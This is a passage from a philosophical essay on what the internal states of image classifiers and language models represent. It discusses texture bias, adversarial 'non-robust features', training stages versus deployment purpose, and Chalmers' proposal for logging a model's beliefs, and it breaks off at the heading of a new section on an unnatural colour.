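In 2018, many researchers thought that image classifiers recognized objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that had the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters all over a picture.)

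The researchers made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 categories of animals and objects. They started only from pictures that all four networks in the test already classified correctly. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category.

When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, matched the shape in 22.1% of such cases, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50 gave the image of the cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

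Much of this comes from the training photographs. One network in the study could use only patches nine pixels wide, too small to show the shape of an animal. The correct label was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time.

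### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is a photograph altered so slightly that people notice no difference, but a network's answer changes completely. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the network is often responding to patterns that really do predict the label, rather than to meaningless noise, as many researchers had thought.

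As a simplified example of such a pattern, suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. In pictures of cats, the same half of the pixels are always on average 0.01 brighter than usual, and the other half are 0.01 darker. In all other pictures it is the other way round. A network that adds the differences in the first half and subtracts those in the second gets a total of about 100 for cats and −100 for everything else, since random variation mostly cancels out. But changing each pixel by 0.02 in the right direction, which few people would notice, moves the total from −100 to 100.

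Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern like this useful but non-robust. Let f(x) be the total for picture x, and let y be 1 if the label is "cat" and −1 if it isn't. Let δ be any alteration small enough to count as invisible. Then, on average over the training distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] < 0$$

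The total goes with the label in untouched pictures, but goes against it once someone has chosen the worst alteration for each picture.

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, the researchers randomly assigned a new category to each training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories. They altered each picture slightly until an ordinary classifier placed it in the new category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, the resulting set looks like a collection of mislabelled photographs. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The same procedure on a simplified version of ImageNet gave a score of 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

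The alterations can slightly strengthen the visible signs of the new category, which may explain a little of this success. Another version of the experiment used a fixed rule instead of a random choice, so all the dogs might become "cats". The visible cues then consistently pointed to the wrong answer for the later test. The new classifiers still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, so the invisible patterns must carry a lot of information about ordinary photographs.

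### What current models rely on

Later work has weakened the texture result as a general claim about networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the misleading texture in the 2018 pictures covered the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons of shapes. They instead removed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed texture but preserved edges. When the pictures were cut into a six-by-six grid and the pieces shuffled, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape (the shape of small parts).

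That conclusion is a little too strong. By the researchers' own measures, the filter left about half of the texture in a picture, but the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so the comparison favours shape. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ResNet-50 uses almost nothing but texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a further problem with the 2018 pictures. When networks trained on ImageNet could choose from all the categories they had learned, they named the shape's category 4% of the time, the texture's 21% of the time, and usually neither. The original score ignores answers that match neither, so a network that is right about shape 8% of the time and texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one that is right 80% and 20% of the time.

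Newer networks rely more on shape, particularly those that learned from pictures together with text. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, was the network closest to people. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the 2018 pictures to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Most of the models went by shape 53% to 74% of the time. One model's figure ranged from 49% to 72% depending on how the question was worded. The models' image-processing part kept information about both cues, but the language part tended to suppress one of them. An answer based on texture is therefore poor evidence that a network has no state that tracks shape.

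But classifiers trained without language can still favour texture, as *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* reported in 2026 for standard networks trained on a small version of ImageNet. The most recent vision-language models don't follow a single human-like pattern either. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested them on seven other conflicts between cues. When a picture combined the coarse outlines of one object with the fine detail of another, people chose the object that matched the outlines 79.5% of the time, and four of the models did so 42% to 60% of the time. When a picture of one thing had the name of another written across it, people went by the picture 67.5% of the time, while models within a single family did so anywhere from 29.4% to 96.5% of the time.

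*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea of invisible patterns to medical images. Researchers still disagree about how many of these strange responses the patterns explain.

### What the "cat" state tracks

Suppose a classifier answers "cat" because it is in a state C, and C depends on an invisible pattern. In ordinary training photographs, C occurs with both cats and the pattern. Radioactivity had no part in causing the beep of the detector that beeps at red, radioactive things, but the cat does help to cause C, because light from its fur leaves the pattern in the picture. Tye's "because" clause therefore excludes neither the cat nor the pattern, and anyone who prefers the more distant cause, as Gray does, can say that C represents cats.

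Suppose someone alters a photograph of a dog so that it contains the pattern, and C occurs. C is accurate if it represents the pattern but mistaken if it represents cats. What C represents depends on whether the optimal conditions include altered photographs. If they do, C sometimes occurs without a cat under those conditions, so it tracks only the pattern. If they don't, C can represent cats, and its occurrence here is an error like the one with the white plate under a red lamp.

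The choice is especially clear in the classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues trained on randomly relabelled pictures. In that training set, pictures labelled "cat" showed cats no more often than they showed trucks or frogs. If the optimal conditions are those of the training distribution, C can't represent cats. The pattern is the only reasonable candidate, so a dog with the cat pattern is the kind of thing C represents. If the optimal conditions are those of ordinary, unaltered photographs, C comes much closer to tracking cats, and its response to the same dog is a mistake. Using the intended deployment setting gives the same answer as using ordinary photographs, because the researchers built these classifiers to test them on such photographs.

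The cat with elephant skin raises the same issue with a cue that people can see. Let E be the classifier's state that produces the answer "elephant". In ImageNet, elephant skin and elephants appear together. E is accurate about this picture if it represents the texture, but mistaken if it represents elephants. People's answer of "cat" doesn't settle which of these E represents, because the picture contains the texture as well as the shape.

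For Tye's theory, this question concerns what the network's experience would be like. Philosophers disagree about whether experience represents kinds such as cats, but it clearly represents texture and outline. A state that represents wrinkled grey skin would differ in character from one that represents an elephant's outline. A state that represents a pattern humans cannot see might have a character unlike that of any human experience.

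### Real but unfamiliar features

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that some of the patterns networks respond to may be real features of the world that people can't perceive. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, so plumage that looks dull and dark to us may have striking contrasts for them, and nobody would say that the birds are wrong about it. A network's response to a pattern we can't see could likewise be correct, even though people call it a mistake because they judge by what they can see.

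However, Buckner doesn't think a feature is real just because it predicts the label. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light came from, but its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner calls such features artifacts. Another example comes from Buckner's cycling in Germany, where sunlight flickering through one forest reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the visual field. During that period, an aura was a perfect sign of cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

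Tye's definition needs its requirement of optimal conditions to get this example right. The aura occurred when and only when Buckner was in the sunlit forest, and the light there caused it, so one can deny that it represented the forest only by saying that a brain having a migraine is not in optimal conditions. There is no agreed equivalent of a migraine that would show a network's conditions are not optimal.

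One way Buckner suggests to separate real features from artifacts is to check whether networks of different designs respond to the same feature, since an artifact of one design should not appear in the others. The invisible patterns do fairly well on this test, because alterations made for one network often fool others. But networks trained on the same photographs may learn the same peculiarities of those photographs. If all the photographs of cats came from one brand of camera, for example, every network could learn to predict "cat" from a pattern left by the camera's sensor. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns tied to visible features, such as the fine structure of fur, from patterns that are only artifacts of the data.

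Some altered pictures may involve no predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues themselves accept that such cases exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another explanation, that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features share neurons and interfere with one another. If a bug or interference produces C, the picture may contain neither a cat nor a predictive pattern, in which case C is mistaken on either reading.

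There is also evidence that some of the features are fairly familiar to people. In experiments by Zhou and Firestone that Buckner describes, people guessed which labels a computer had given to nonsense pictures, and did much better than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. C would then be a state that represents looking like a cat, at least for these pictures, and people have experiences of that sort all the time.

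Buckner's argument shows that an odd response need not be an error, but it doesn't show that any particular odd response is accurate. Even if the feature is real, we still have to explain why C represents that feature rather than the cat that produced it.

### The case for idealized conditions

Under idealized ecological conditions, the photographs are unaltered, the animal is in plain view, and the light is good. These conditions give the answer most people would expect, which is that C tracks cats and a doctored picture of a dog causes an error.

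Tye treats human vision the same way, counting a red lamp or an inverting lens as a departure from optimal conditions however long it is in place. A network trained on an odd set of photographs seems to be in much the same position as the person who works behind tinted windows. We don't let the windows determine what that person's states represent, and it would be strange to treat the network's training differently.

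A more important advantage of idealized conditions is that they allow for a misleading training set. Engineers whose classifier labels a dog on a sofa as a cat will blame the training photographs. But if the training distribution fixes the content of the classifier's state, that state may represent sofas, or cats on sofas. If it represents sofas, it is right about the dog's picture, and the photographs can't have misled the network. A theory that always adjusts the content to fit whatever cue worked in training rules out a kind of error that engineers deal with constantly.

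Idealized conditions also keep content stable when attackers appear. Even if a company's users upload thousands of altered pictures, those pictures depart from ideal conditions, so C still represents cats.

### The case against idealized conditions

An appeal to ideal conditions must specify which conditions are ideal, and the choice is not obvious. Unaltered daylight photographs of animals seem a natural standard for a pet classifier, but people also recognize cats in cartoons and cave paintings, and it is unclear whether those count as normal conditions. For other classifiers, there is hardly any ordinary notion of seeing things properly. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images often rely on colour, and that those trained on satellite images rely heavily on texture, though texture may be the right cue for identifying a field of crops from above.

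Choosing the conditions in which C correlates with cats is circular, because it assumes that C is supposed to represent cats. Calling the altered photographs "tampered with" has a similar weakness. Any two photographs differ in thousands of pixels, and an alteration counts as tiny, and as a trick, by the standards of human vision. Ilyas and colleagues stress that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other predictive feature.

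Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise another version of the problem, which they take from Fodor. They ask why a state that correlates with dogs in ideal conditions represents dogs and not dogs-in-ideal-conditions, since every dog in those conditions is both.

Even if the ideal conditions are agreed on, the network may never have tracked the intended property. Good light and a clear view remove one source of error, but they don't turn a fur detector into a cat detector. In perfect daylight, a state that depends on the texture of fur will not occur for a hairless cat and will occur for a cushion with a realistic fur cover. Both are ordinary things in plain view, and excluding them just because the network gets them wrong would again be circular. If they are included, the state tracks the texture. Likewise, the imaginary sofa detector would track sofas in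 ideal conditions, as it did in training.

Idealization therefore works best for networks that already track the intended property and go wrong only when something interferes. It can correct for a doctored photograph, but it can't create a connection with cats if the network doesn't already have one. It doesn't justify the engineers' complaint about the sofas unless they can also appeal to what they meant the state to detect.

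### What further learning would make a state track

A network that confuses cats with fur cushions might learn the difference with more experience. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) uses this possibility to define content. If a state N currently correlates with a set of features F in environment E, its content is the property F+ that N would track better in E if properly working error-correcting learning changed N at all.

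The system has to learn in a way that lets it detect its own errors without being told about them. Buckner's example is a system that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. It has already learned to predict feathers and quacking when it is in its duck state. The decoy doesn't quack, so the prediction fails, and the system gives more weight to quacking in future. Because features such as quacking, feathers and floating tend to occur together, changes that make the state track real ducks more closely reduce later errors and tend to last, while other changes cause more errors and more revision.

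Buckner applies this to a three-year-old who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. The girl had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so there was no earlier period in which her cat state occurred only with cats. But she would soon learn to tell them apart, and Buckner concludes that the state meant *cat* even while she was getting it wrong.

Buckner contrasts this approach with theories that look to "some idealized past or counterfactual present". Historical theories appeal to what a state tracked, or was useful for tracking, while the system was learning. Idealizing theories place the unchanged system in better hypothetical surroundings, whereas Buckner asks what the system would learn from its actual surroundings. Buckner's theory is still hypothetical, but the system's own ability to discover mistakes constrains the answer, and no one has to decide in advance which conditions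 are good.

The theory is initially hard to apply to the texture-based classifier. The classifier's weights are frozen, so it will keep labelling fur cushions as cats. Buckner says that if frogs, which keep snapping at pellets that look like flies, can't revise their states in response to error, those states have no content of this more ambitious kind. The same seems to be true of a frozen classifier.

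If the engineers resumed training with more ImageNet photographs, the network would be under little pressure to abandon texture, since texture works well for those photographs. Training on the repainted photographs that Geirhos and colleagues used would push it towards shape. The content of the "cat" state would therefore depend on which pictures came next. Buckner would not accept either result as it stands, because in both cases the correct answers come from labels. A person who supplies the label "cat" has already decided what the state is supposed to represent, which is what a theory of content is meant to explain.

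Buckner's theory works better for a network that learns by predicting what comes next in a video. If a fur cushion activates the network's cat state, the network will predict movement, but the cushion will stay still. If someone adds the invisible cat pattern to a dog, the network will predict cat behavior, but the dog will bark. Each failed prediction reduces the influence of the misleading cue, and the state comes to track cats more closely. On the theory, the state already represents cats during this correction, so its early responses to the cushion and the altered dog are errors. With only still pictures, far fewer predictions would fail, and the network might never learn to separate cats from their texture.

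Buckner doesn't use this theory to settle what an experience is like. The theory concerns flexible, concept-like representations, which build on simpler states whose contents come from evolution or basic learning. There is good reason not to extend it to what experiences are like. Buckner retells William James's report that claret and Burgundy at first tasted almost the same to him, and that he learned to tell them apart with practice. If each early sip already represented the wine that James would later learn to recognize, and if what an experience is like is simply what it represents, the two wines would have tasted clearly different from the beginning, and James would not have needed to learn to tell them apart.

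## A language model trained to predict text and used to answer questions

Engineers who blame the photographs for a classifier's mistakes need some basis for saying what its states were supposed to detect. For a chatbot, training and use suggest different views of what its states are supposed to detect, because its makers train a network to predict text and then offer it to people who want their questions answered.

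In the first stage, which developers call pre-training, the model predicts existing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If p is the probability that it gives to the token that comes next, the loss for a text consisting of the tokens x₁ to xₙ is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is low if the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next in the text. In the second stage, the developers write or choose examples of good answers, and the program trains the model to predict them.

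The third stage is reinforcement learning, often from human feedback. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how it works. Developers pick prompts, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb or a factual question with only one true answer. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by norms such as honesty and harmlessness. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is then adjusted so that its answers score highly on that network. Developers also use tasks that a program can check, such as sums and coding problems.

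Each stage of a chatbot's training has its own distribution, so "the training distribution" is ambiguous. Pre-training uses existing text, mostly from web pages and books. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller and more carefully selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the developers supply the prompts but the model produces the answers, so the distribution changes as the model does. After release, the model's weights are normally frozen, and people type whatever they like.

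### Which stage counts

Suppose a chatbot has an internal state, A, that leads it to answer "yes" when someone asks whether a claim is true. Many people write that bats are blind and that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, though both claims are false. At the end of pre-training, A occurs with the claims that writers usually affirm, including these two. The people who rank the chatbot's answers know that the wall isn't visible from the Moon but believe that bats are blind, so they rank "yes" low for the wall and high for bats. By the end of reinforcement learning, A occurs with just the claims that the rankers believe.

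| Source of A's content | What A represents | A occurs with the claim about bats | A doesn't occur with the claim about the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Writers usually affirm the claim | Accurate | Mistaken |
| Reinforcement learning | The people ranking the answers believe the claim | Accurate | Accurate |
| Intended use | The claim is true | Mistaken | Accurate |

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* defends a view close to the first two rows. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of answers. If so, anyone who holds that training determines content must decide which stages of training matter.

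If only pre-training matters, later training can introduce errors into A but can't correct any. A would now be wrong about the wall, which is odd because the chatbot's answer about the wall has improved.

If only the last stage of training matters, a brief final round can affect the content of every state in the model. Suppose a law firm downloads a chatbot and spends a day training it to review contracts. A state that helps the model translate Welsh never occurs during that training, so it would lose its content even if none of the weights behind it had changed.

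Counting all the stages together requires some way of weighting them. Suppose that pre-training used ten trillion tokens and reinforcement learning ten billion. If every token has equal weight, pre-training makes up 99.9% of the total, so the result is almost the same as counting pre-training alone. If each stage has equal weight, the result may be quite different. Suppose that what writers affirm differs from what the rankers believe in a fifth of the cases where A occurs, and that A follows what writers affirm throughout pre-training and what the rankers believe throughout reinforcement learning. Each content then fits 90% of the cases overall. With a threshold of 0.95, as in the looser version of Tye's definition, A would represent neither. On the strict definition, A represents neither however the stages are weighted, because it tracks neither across all of them.

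One can also consider only the training stage that shaped the state in question. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes Dretske's 1981 theory in similar terms, as appealing to the end of the learning period associated with a particular state. On this approach, the state that helps with Welsh would keep the content it acquired in pre-training, while A would get its content from reinforcement learning.

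It can be hard to tell which training stage shaped a state, because many states develop in pre-training and survive the later ones. In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states that help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry useful information. But a state may also persist because nothing in the later training depended on it. To tell these cases apart, one can ask whether the program would have changed the weights behind the state if the state had led to bad answers at that stage. In the case of the Welsh state and the contracts, the program wouldn't have changed those weights, since no answer about contracts depended on that state.

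This seems the best of the four options, though it means that a model has no single set of optimal conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a similar possibility for systems that combine language models with memory and other tools, since the components of these systems might acquire content through different histories. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory also argues against looking for a single kind of representation in a network, noting that the brain appears to have several.

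### Functions that come from training

The last row of the table goes beyond Tye's definition. Users will ask about bats, and A will occur when they do, so A doesn't strictly track truth in ordinary use. A can represent truth only if its function is to identify true claims, in which case its response to the question about bats is a failure.

Functions can enter a theory like Tye's through its account of optimal conditions. In 1977 Dennis Stampe proposed that a state represents whatever it is causally correlated with under optimal conditions. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, he took these to be the biologically normal conditions that "guarantee the well-functioning" of the mechanisms that produce the state. On this approach, whatever gives a mechanism its function also helps determine its optimal conditions.

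Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network's states functions much as natural selection gives functions to organs. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas a training program changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. They think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems right. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that on some prominent theories, such as Shea's, learning is enough to give states functions, even without selection.

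The functions are harder to identify. Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Butlin argues that language models can't understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks, which limits what they can represent. Butlin is more hopeful about chatbots, because they take part in conversation and might get their concepts from a linguistic community, as Putnam and Burge thought people do.

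Goldstein and Levinstein reply to this kind of worry by arguing that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. A model that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook would benefit from states that track physical facts. Their main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers trained separate classifiers, called probes, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board.

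In a board game, though, the rules and the list of moves determine the whole state of the board, whereas text about bats doesn't determine the facts about bats, since people can write false things about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore treat pre-training as a likely source of content about the world only in restricted domains such as games. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so. They think reinforcement learning from human feedback supplies an ultimate function that concerns the world, because the rankings reward truthful answers. A state that helped produce true answers during this stage would misrepresent the world when it contributes to a false answer.

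The example of the bats is a problem for this argument. The rankers rewarded the false answer because they believed it, and they would have penalized the true one. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system need not be accurate to have the function of representing the world, and give the example of prey animals, which often react to predators that aren't there. But a prey animal's survival depends on whether there really is a predator, whereas a chatbot's reward depends on what the rankers believe, even when they are wrong. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* therefore seems closer to the truth about human rankings. The case for content about the world is better when a program checks the answers, for instance by running the model's code, because the reward then doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the answer.

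Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects more generally that theories of this kind became credible by explaining animals that evolved to feed and escape danger, and that they lose their explanatory force for systems selected for linguistic adequacy. The objection is reasonable for training that rewards only plausible wording, but it applies less clearly to a model that loses reward when its code fails to run.

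A theory based on functions can give very different results from Tye's definition. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a chatbot trained only on text may have states about the world, while CLIP doesn't, because matching pictures with captions gives it no function that depends on how the world is. Tye's definition doesn't require such a function. Under his definition, a state of CLIP represents red if it occurs when and only when a picture shows something red, and because the thing is red. A text model's state for the word "red" occurs whenever the word does, including in the sentence "Nothing here is red", so it doesn't track the presence of red things.

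Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, the prompt paired some colour words with numerical colour codes, and the language model GPT-3 supplied codes for other colour words. The colours themselves determined which codes were correct. The model's weights didn't change, so whatever it learned was lost when it finished. If this counts as learning, then a model's use, as well as its training, can help determine what its states represent, and the same state might represent different things in two conversations.

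### What word embeddings represent

Simpler models avoid the problem of multiple training stages. Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013, was one of the first widely used methods for producing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a word. A talk summary from Umeå University presents Word2Vec as a relatively straightforward case for a theory of representation because it involves no fine-tuning.

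In one version of Word2Vec, the program goes through a large body of text and trains each word's embedding to predict the words around it. If v is the embedding of the word w, and u is a second list of numbers for a possible neighbour c, the model's probability for that neighbour is

$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,u_c \cdot v_w}}{\sum_{k} e^{\,u_k \cdot v_w}}$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and k runs over the whole vocabulary. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "tomato" and "pepper", end up with similar embeddings because those embeddings are used to predict similar neighbours.

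Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies Ruth Millikan's teleosemantic theory to embeddings. Teleosemantic theories base content on function, and on Millikan's version, what a state represents depends on how other parts of the system use it. Mallory argues that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe how things are and direct a response, as an alarm call might indicate danger and make the herd run. The descriptive content of an embedding concerns the contexts in which a word appears, so the embedding of "tomato" describes how people use the word, not the fruit.

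Mallory also argues that a change from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in what they represent. In a well-known example described by Goldstein and Levinstein, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen". On Mallory's account, this would mean that the contexts of "king" differ from those of "man" in much the same way as the contexts of "queen" differ from those of "woman".

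Researchers have found that the embeddings of colour words in models trained only on text stand in similarity relations that partly match those people perceive among colours. These embeddings could represent colours themselves, but they could also represent the contexts in which colour words appear, since people write about red and orange in more similar contexts than red and green. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not settle what a state represents, since several sets of things can share one structure.

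Mallory's account makes no claim about experience. If we combine it with Tye's view that content is character, the character of any experience that went with the embedding of "red" would consist in facts about which words appear near "red", and would have nothing to do with how red looks. It is hard to imagine what that would be like, though Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of language models may be partly or wholly alien to us.

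### Functions that come from use

At the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), Iwan Williams gave a talk called *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*. Etiological functions come from a system's causal history, and metasemantics is the study of what gives a state its content. Williams argues that AI systems are artefacts, so the intentions of the people who design, deploy and use them are a better source of functions than their training.

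Williams calls functions of this kind deployment functions. A whole system has the deployment function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its makers trained it only to predict tokens. A component gets its function from that of the system. If the system's function is to do G, and a component contributes to G by doing F, then the component has the function of doing F.

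According to Williams, Clint Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks can't get functions from intentions. Unlike a watchmaker, who knows what each gear is for, engineers don't design the internal states of a neural network and usually have no beliefs about what those states do. Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known this, but Williams holds that forming these plates was still a function of the minerals, because it is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. Likewise, by intending a chatbot to give true answers, engineers can give functions to internal states they have never heard of.

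This answers Hurshman's objection if an intention about the whole is enough to set a standard for its parts, which seems plausible for ordinary artefacts. For example, a batch of yeast can fail to do its job even if the cook knows nothing about yeast.

Williams sets three requirements for an account of functions in AI systems. First, it should imply that a component is malfunctioning when it fails to make its usual contribution, rather than merely having a different effect. Second, it should allow for misrepresentation, which occurs when a component that is supposed to carry information about something fails to do so. Etiological functions meet these two requirements too. Third, the functions should matter to the explanations that researchers want. People who study the insides of AI models usually want to predict failures and make the models more useful. For that, they need to know how a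 component contributes to the model's present tasks, and what it did in training may not be relevant.

Deployment functions also help with the circularity problem for idealized conditions, because engineers can appeal to the purpose of the whole system without assuming anything about what its states represent.

But the system's purpose may not give a state the content one expects. Suppose a company uses the chatbot to answer factual questions, and A still responds to what writers usually affirm, as it did after pre-training. A helps because what writers affirm is usually true, so its function could be to carry information about the truth or about what writers affirm. A may help the chatbot give true answers by tracking what people write, as the minerals help the concrete last by forming plates. A would then correctly track what people write about bats, and the chatbot's mistake would come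 from relying on common opinion. An account of deployment functions needs a further reason to prefer truth, just as Tye's definition needs a reason to prefer the colour of a tomato to the state of the retina.

### Two users of one model

Suppose this further reason is available, so that a state's content does follow the purpose people have for the system. Williams (2025) mentions chatbots, translation, sentiment analysis and document review among the uses of a single trained model. Even the same question can serve different purposes. A student might type "Are bats blind?" to learn about bats, and a folklorist might type it to learn what people commonly say about them. The server does the same calculation for both, and A occurs each time.

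For the student, the system's function is to answer factual questions, so A represents that the claim is true. For the folklorist, its function is to report common opinion, so A represents that people commonly affirm the claim. If an experience's character is its content, and if these states are experiences at all, the two runs differ in what they are like even though nothing in the machine differs between them.

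If the maker's purpose fixes the content of A, a company could change the model's experience in the same way. If its managers decided to sell the chatbot as a tool for studying public opinion instead of as a source of facts, what it is like for the model to be in A would change at that moment, even though nobody had touched the servers. If the managers couldn't agree on what the product is for, there might be no answer as to what the experience is like.

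This is harder to accept than the historical view of Inverted Earth. On that view, two identical networks can also differ in character, but the difference comes from the events that gave them their weights. The folklorist's private purpose has no effect on the model, so it is hard to see how it could make any difference to how things seem to the model.

Williams could fairly reply that the proposal concerns interpretability research, not consciousness. For that research, the dependence on purposes is harmless and even useful. A researcher explaining the student's wrong answer can describe A as misrepresenting the facts about bats, and one explaining the folklorist's right answer can describe A as representing common opinion. These descriptions don't conflict, because they explain different results. But an experience is supposed to have one character at a time, whatever anyone wants to explain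 about it. The difficulty therefore arises only for someone who combines deployment functions with the view that content is character.

Excluding people's purposes isn't arbitrary, even though Tye's theory already allows some things outside a subject to affect its experience. The processes that Cutter and Tye appeal to shape the system, and the student's curiosity about bats doesn't.

One could instead count only the maker's purpose at the time of release. A chair is still for sitting on when someone stands on it to change a light bulb, and a chatbot might keep its original function in the same way. Its function then wouldn't depend on individual users or later changes of plan. But the makers of a general-purpose chatbot mean it to do whatever people reasonably ask, so their purpose includes both the student's and the folklorist's. It therefore doesn't determine whether A represents truth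 or common opinion.

A better reply is that a purpose matters only when it affects the model's input. Many companies add hidden instructions to each user's prompt, and Coelho Mollo and Millière note that these may tell a chatbot to be truthful. If the student's prompt asks for the facts and the folklorist's asks for common sayings, the model's internal states may differ because its inputs do, which could explain a difference in experience. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that two people's aims can change the content when their prompts are identical.

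Developers' aims can also affect a model's weights through training, for example when they tell people to rank honest answers highly. A theory based on training history can take account of such aims without letting private intentions determine experience. So the intended deployment setting looks like a poor basis for phenomenal character, except where the developers' intentions have already affected the model.

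### Chalmers on reading a model's states

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, considers how to find out what an AI system believes and wants. He proposes "thought logging", in which one program would monitor another and record its beliefs, goals and similar states. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning and the belief that a certain move has an 80% chance of leading to a win.

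Externalism, the view that a state's content depends partly on the system's environment, makes such a log harder to produce. Complete knowledge of a model's weights and activations wouldn't be enough to write the entry for A. Chalmers observes that on many theories, a state represents what it correlates with under relevant conditions, which may be the conditions during evolution or training. On other theories, the current environment matters instead. The logging program would therefore need information about the environment, and its designers would have to decide which environment was relevant.

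Chalmers suggests three ways of dealing with this:

- The logging program could receive facts about the environment as well as facts about the model. The difficulty is that some of these facts may be unknown, and it may not be obvious how to specify them.
- The log could record only narrow content, which depends on a system's internal states alone. Chalmers believes that all mental states have narrow content in addition to the kind that depends on the environment.
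- The program could use facts about the environment where they are available and fall back on relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere. For instance, it could write "the clear liquid around here" where it can't establish that a state is about water.

Chalmers finds it "tricky" to say whether a language model's states are mainly about words or also about the world. He thinks language models can at least represent some of the structure of the world outside language, and that they arguably inherit meanings from the natural language they use.

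Narrow content would not depend on users' aims. The student's run and the folklorist's run involve the same internal states, so the log would have the same entry for both. If narrow content also determined what experiences are like, the managers could change their plans without affecting the model's experience. Two networks with the same weights and activations would have the same experience regardless of their training, and nobody would need to choose between the stages of training or between training and use.

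Tye can't adopt this solution without giving up his definition of content in terms of tracking. Someone who did adopt it would have to explain how internal states alone could represent red, and why that content should go with the way red looks. Chalmers doesn't offer narrow content as a theory of experience. He discusses "consciousness logging" separately and thinks it would be harder than thought logging, because it would require scientific theories of how physical or computational states give rise to consciousness. He suggests that even a log of perceptual states might need special tools, such as a way to give its reader an experience of red.

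## A colour that no natural scene can produce

Most of the states discussed so far occur in some set of conditions that could be called optimal, and the difficulty is choosing the right set. In 2025, researchers in California and Washington produced a state of human vision that doesn't occur in any of the candidates, whether those are the conditions in which human eyes evolved, the conditions in which people normally use them, or good light and a clear view.

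### The experiment

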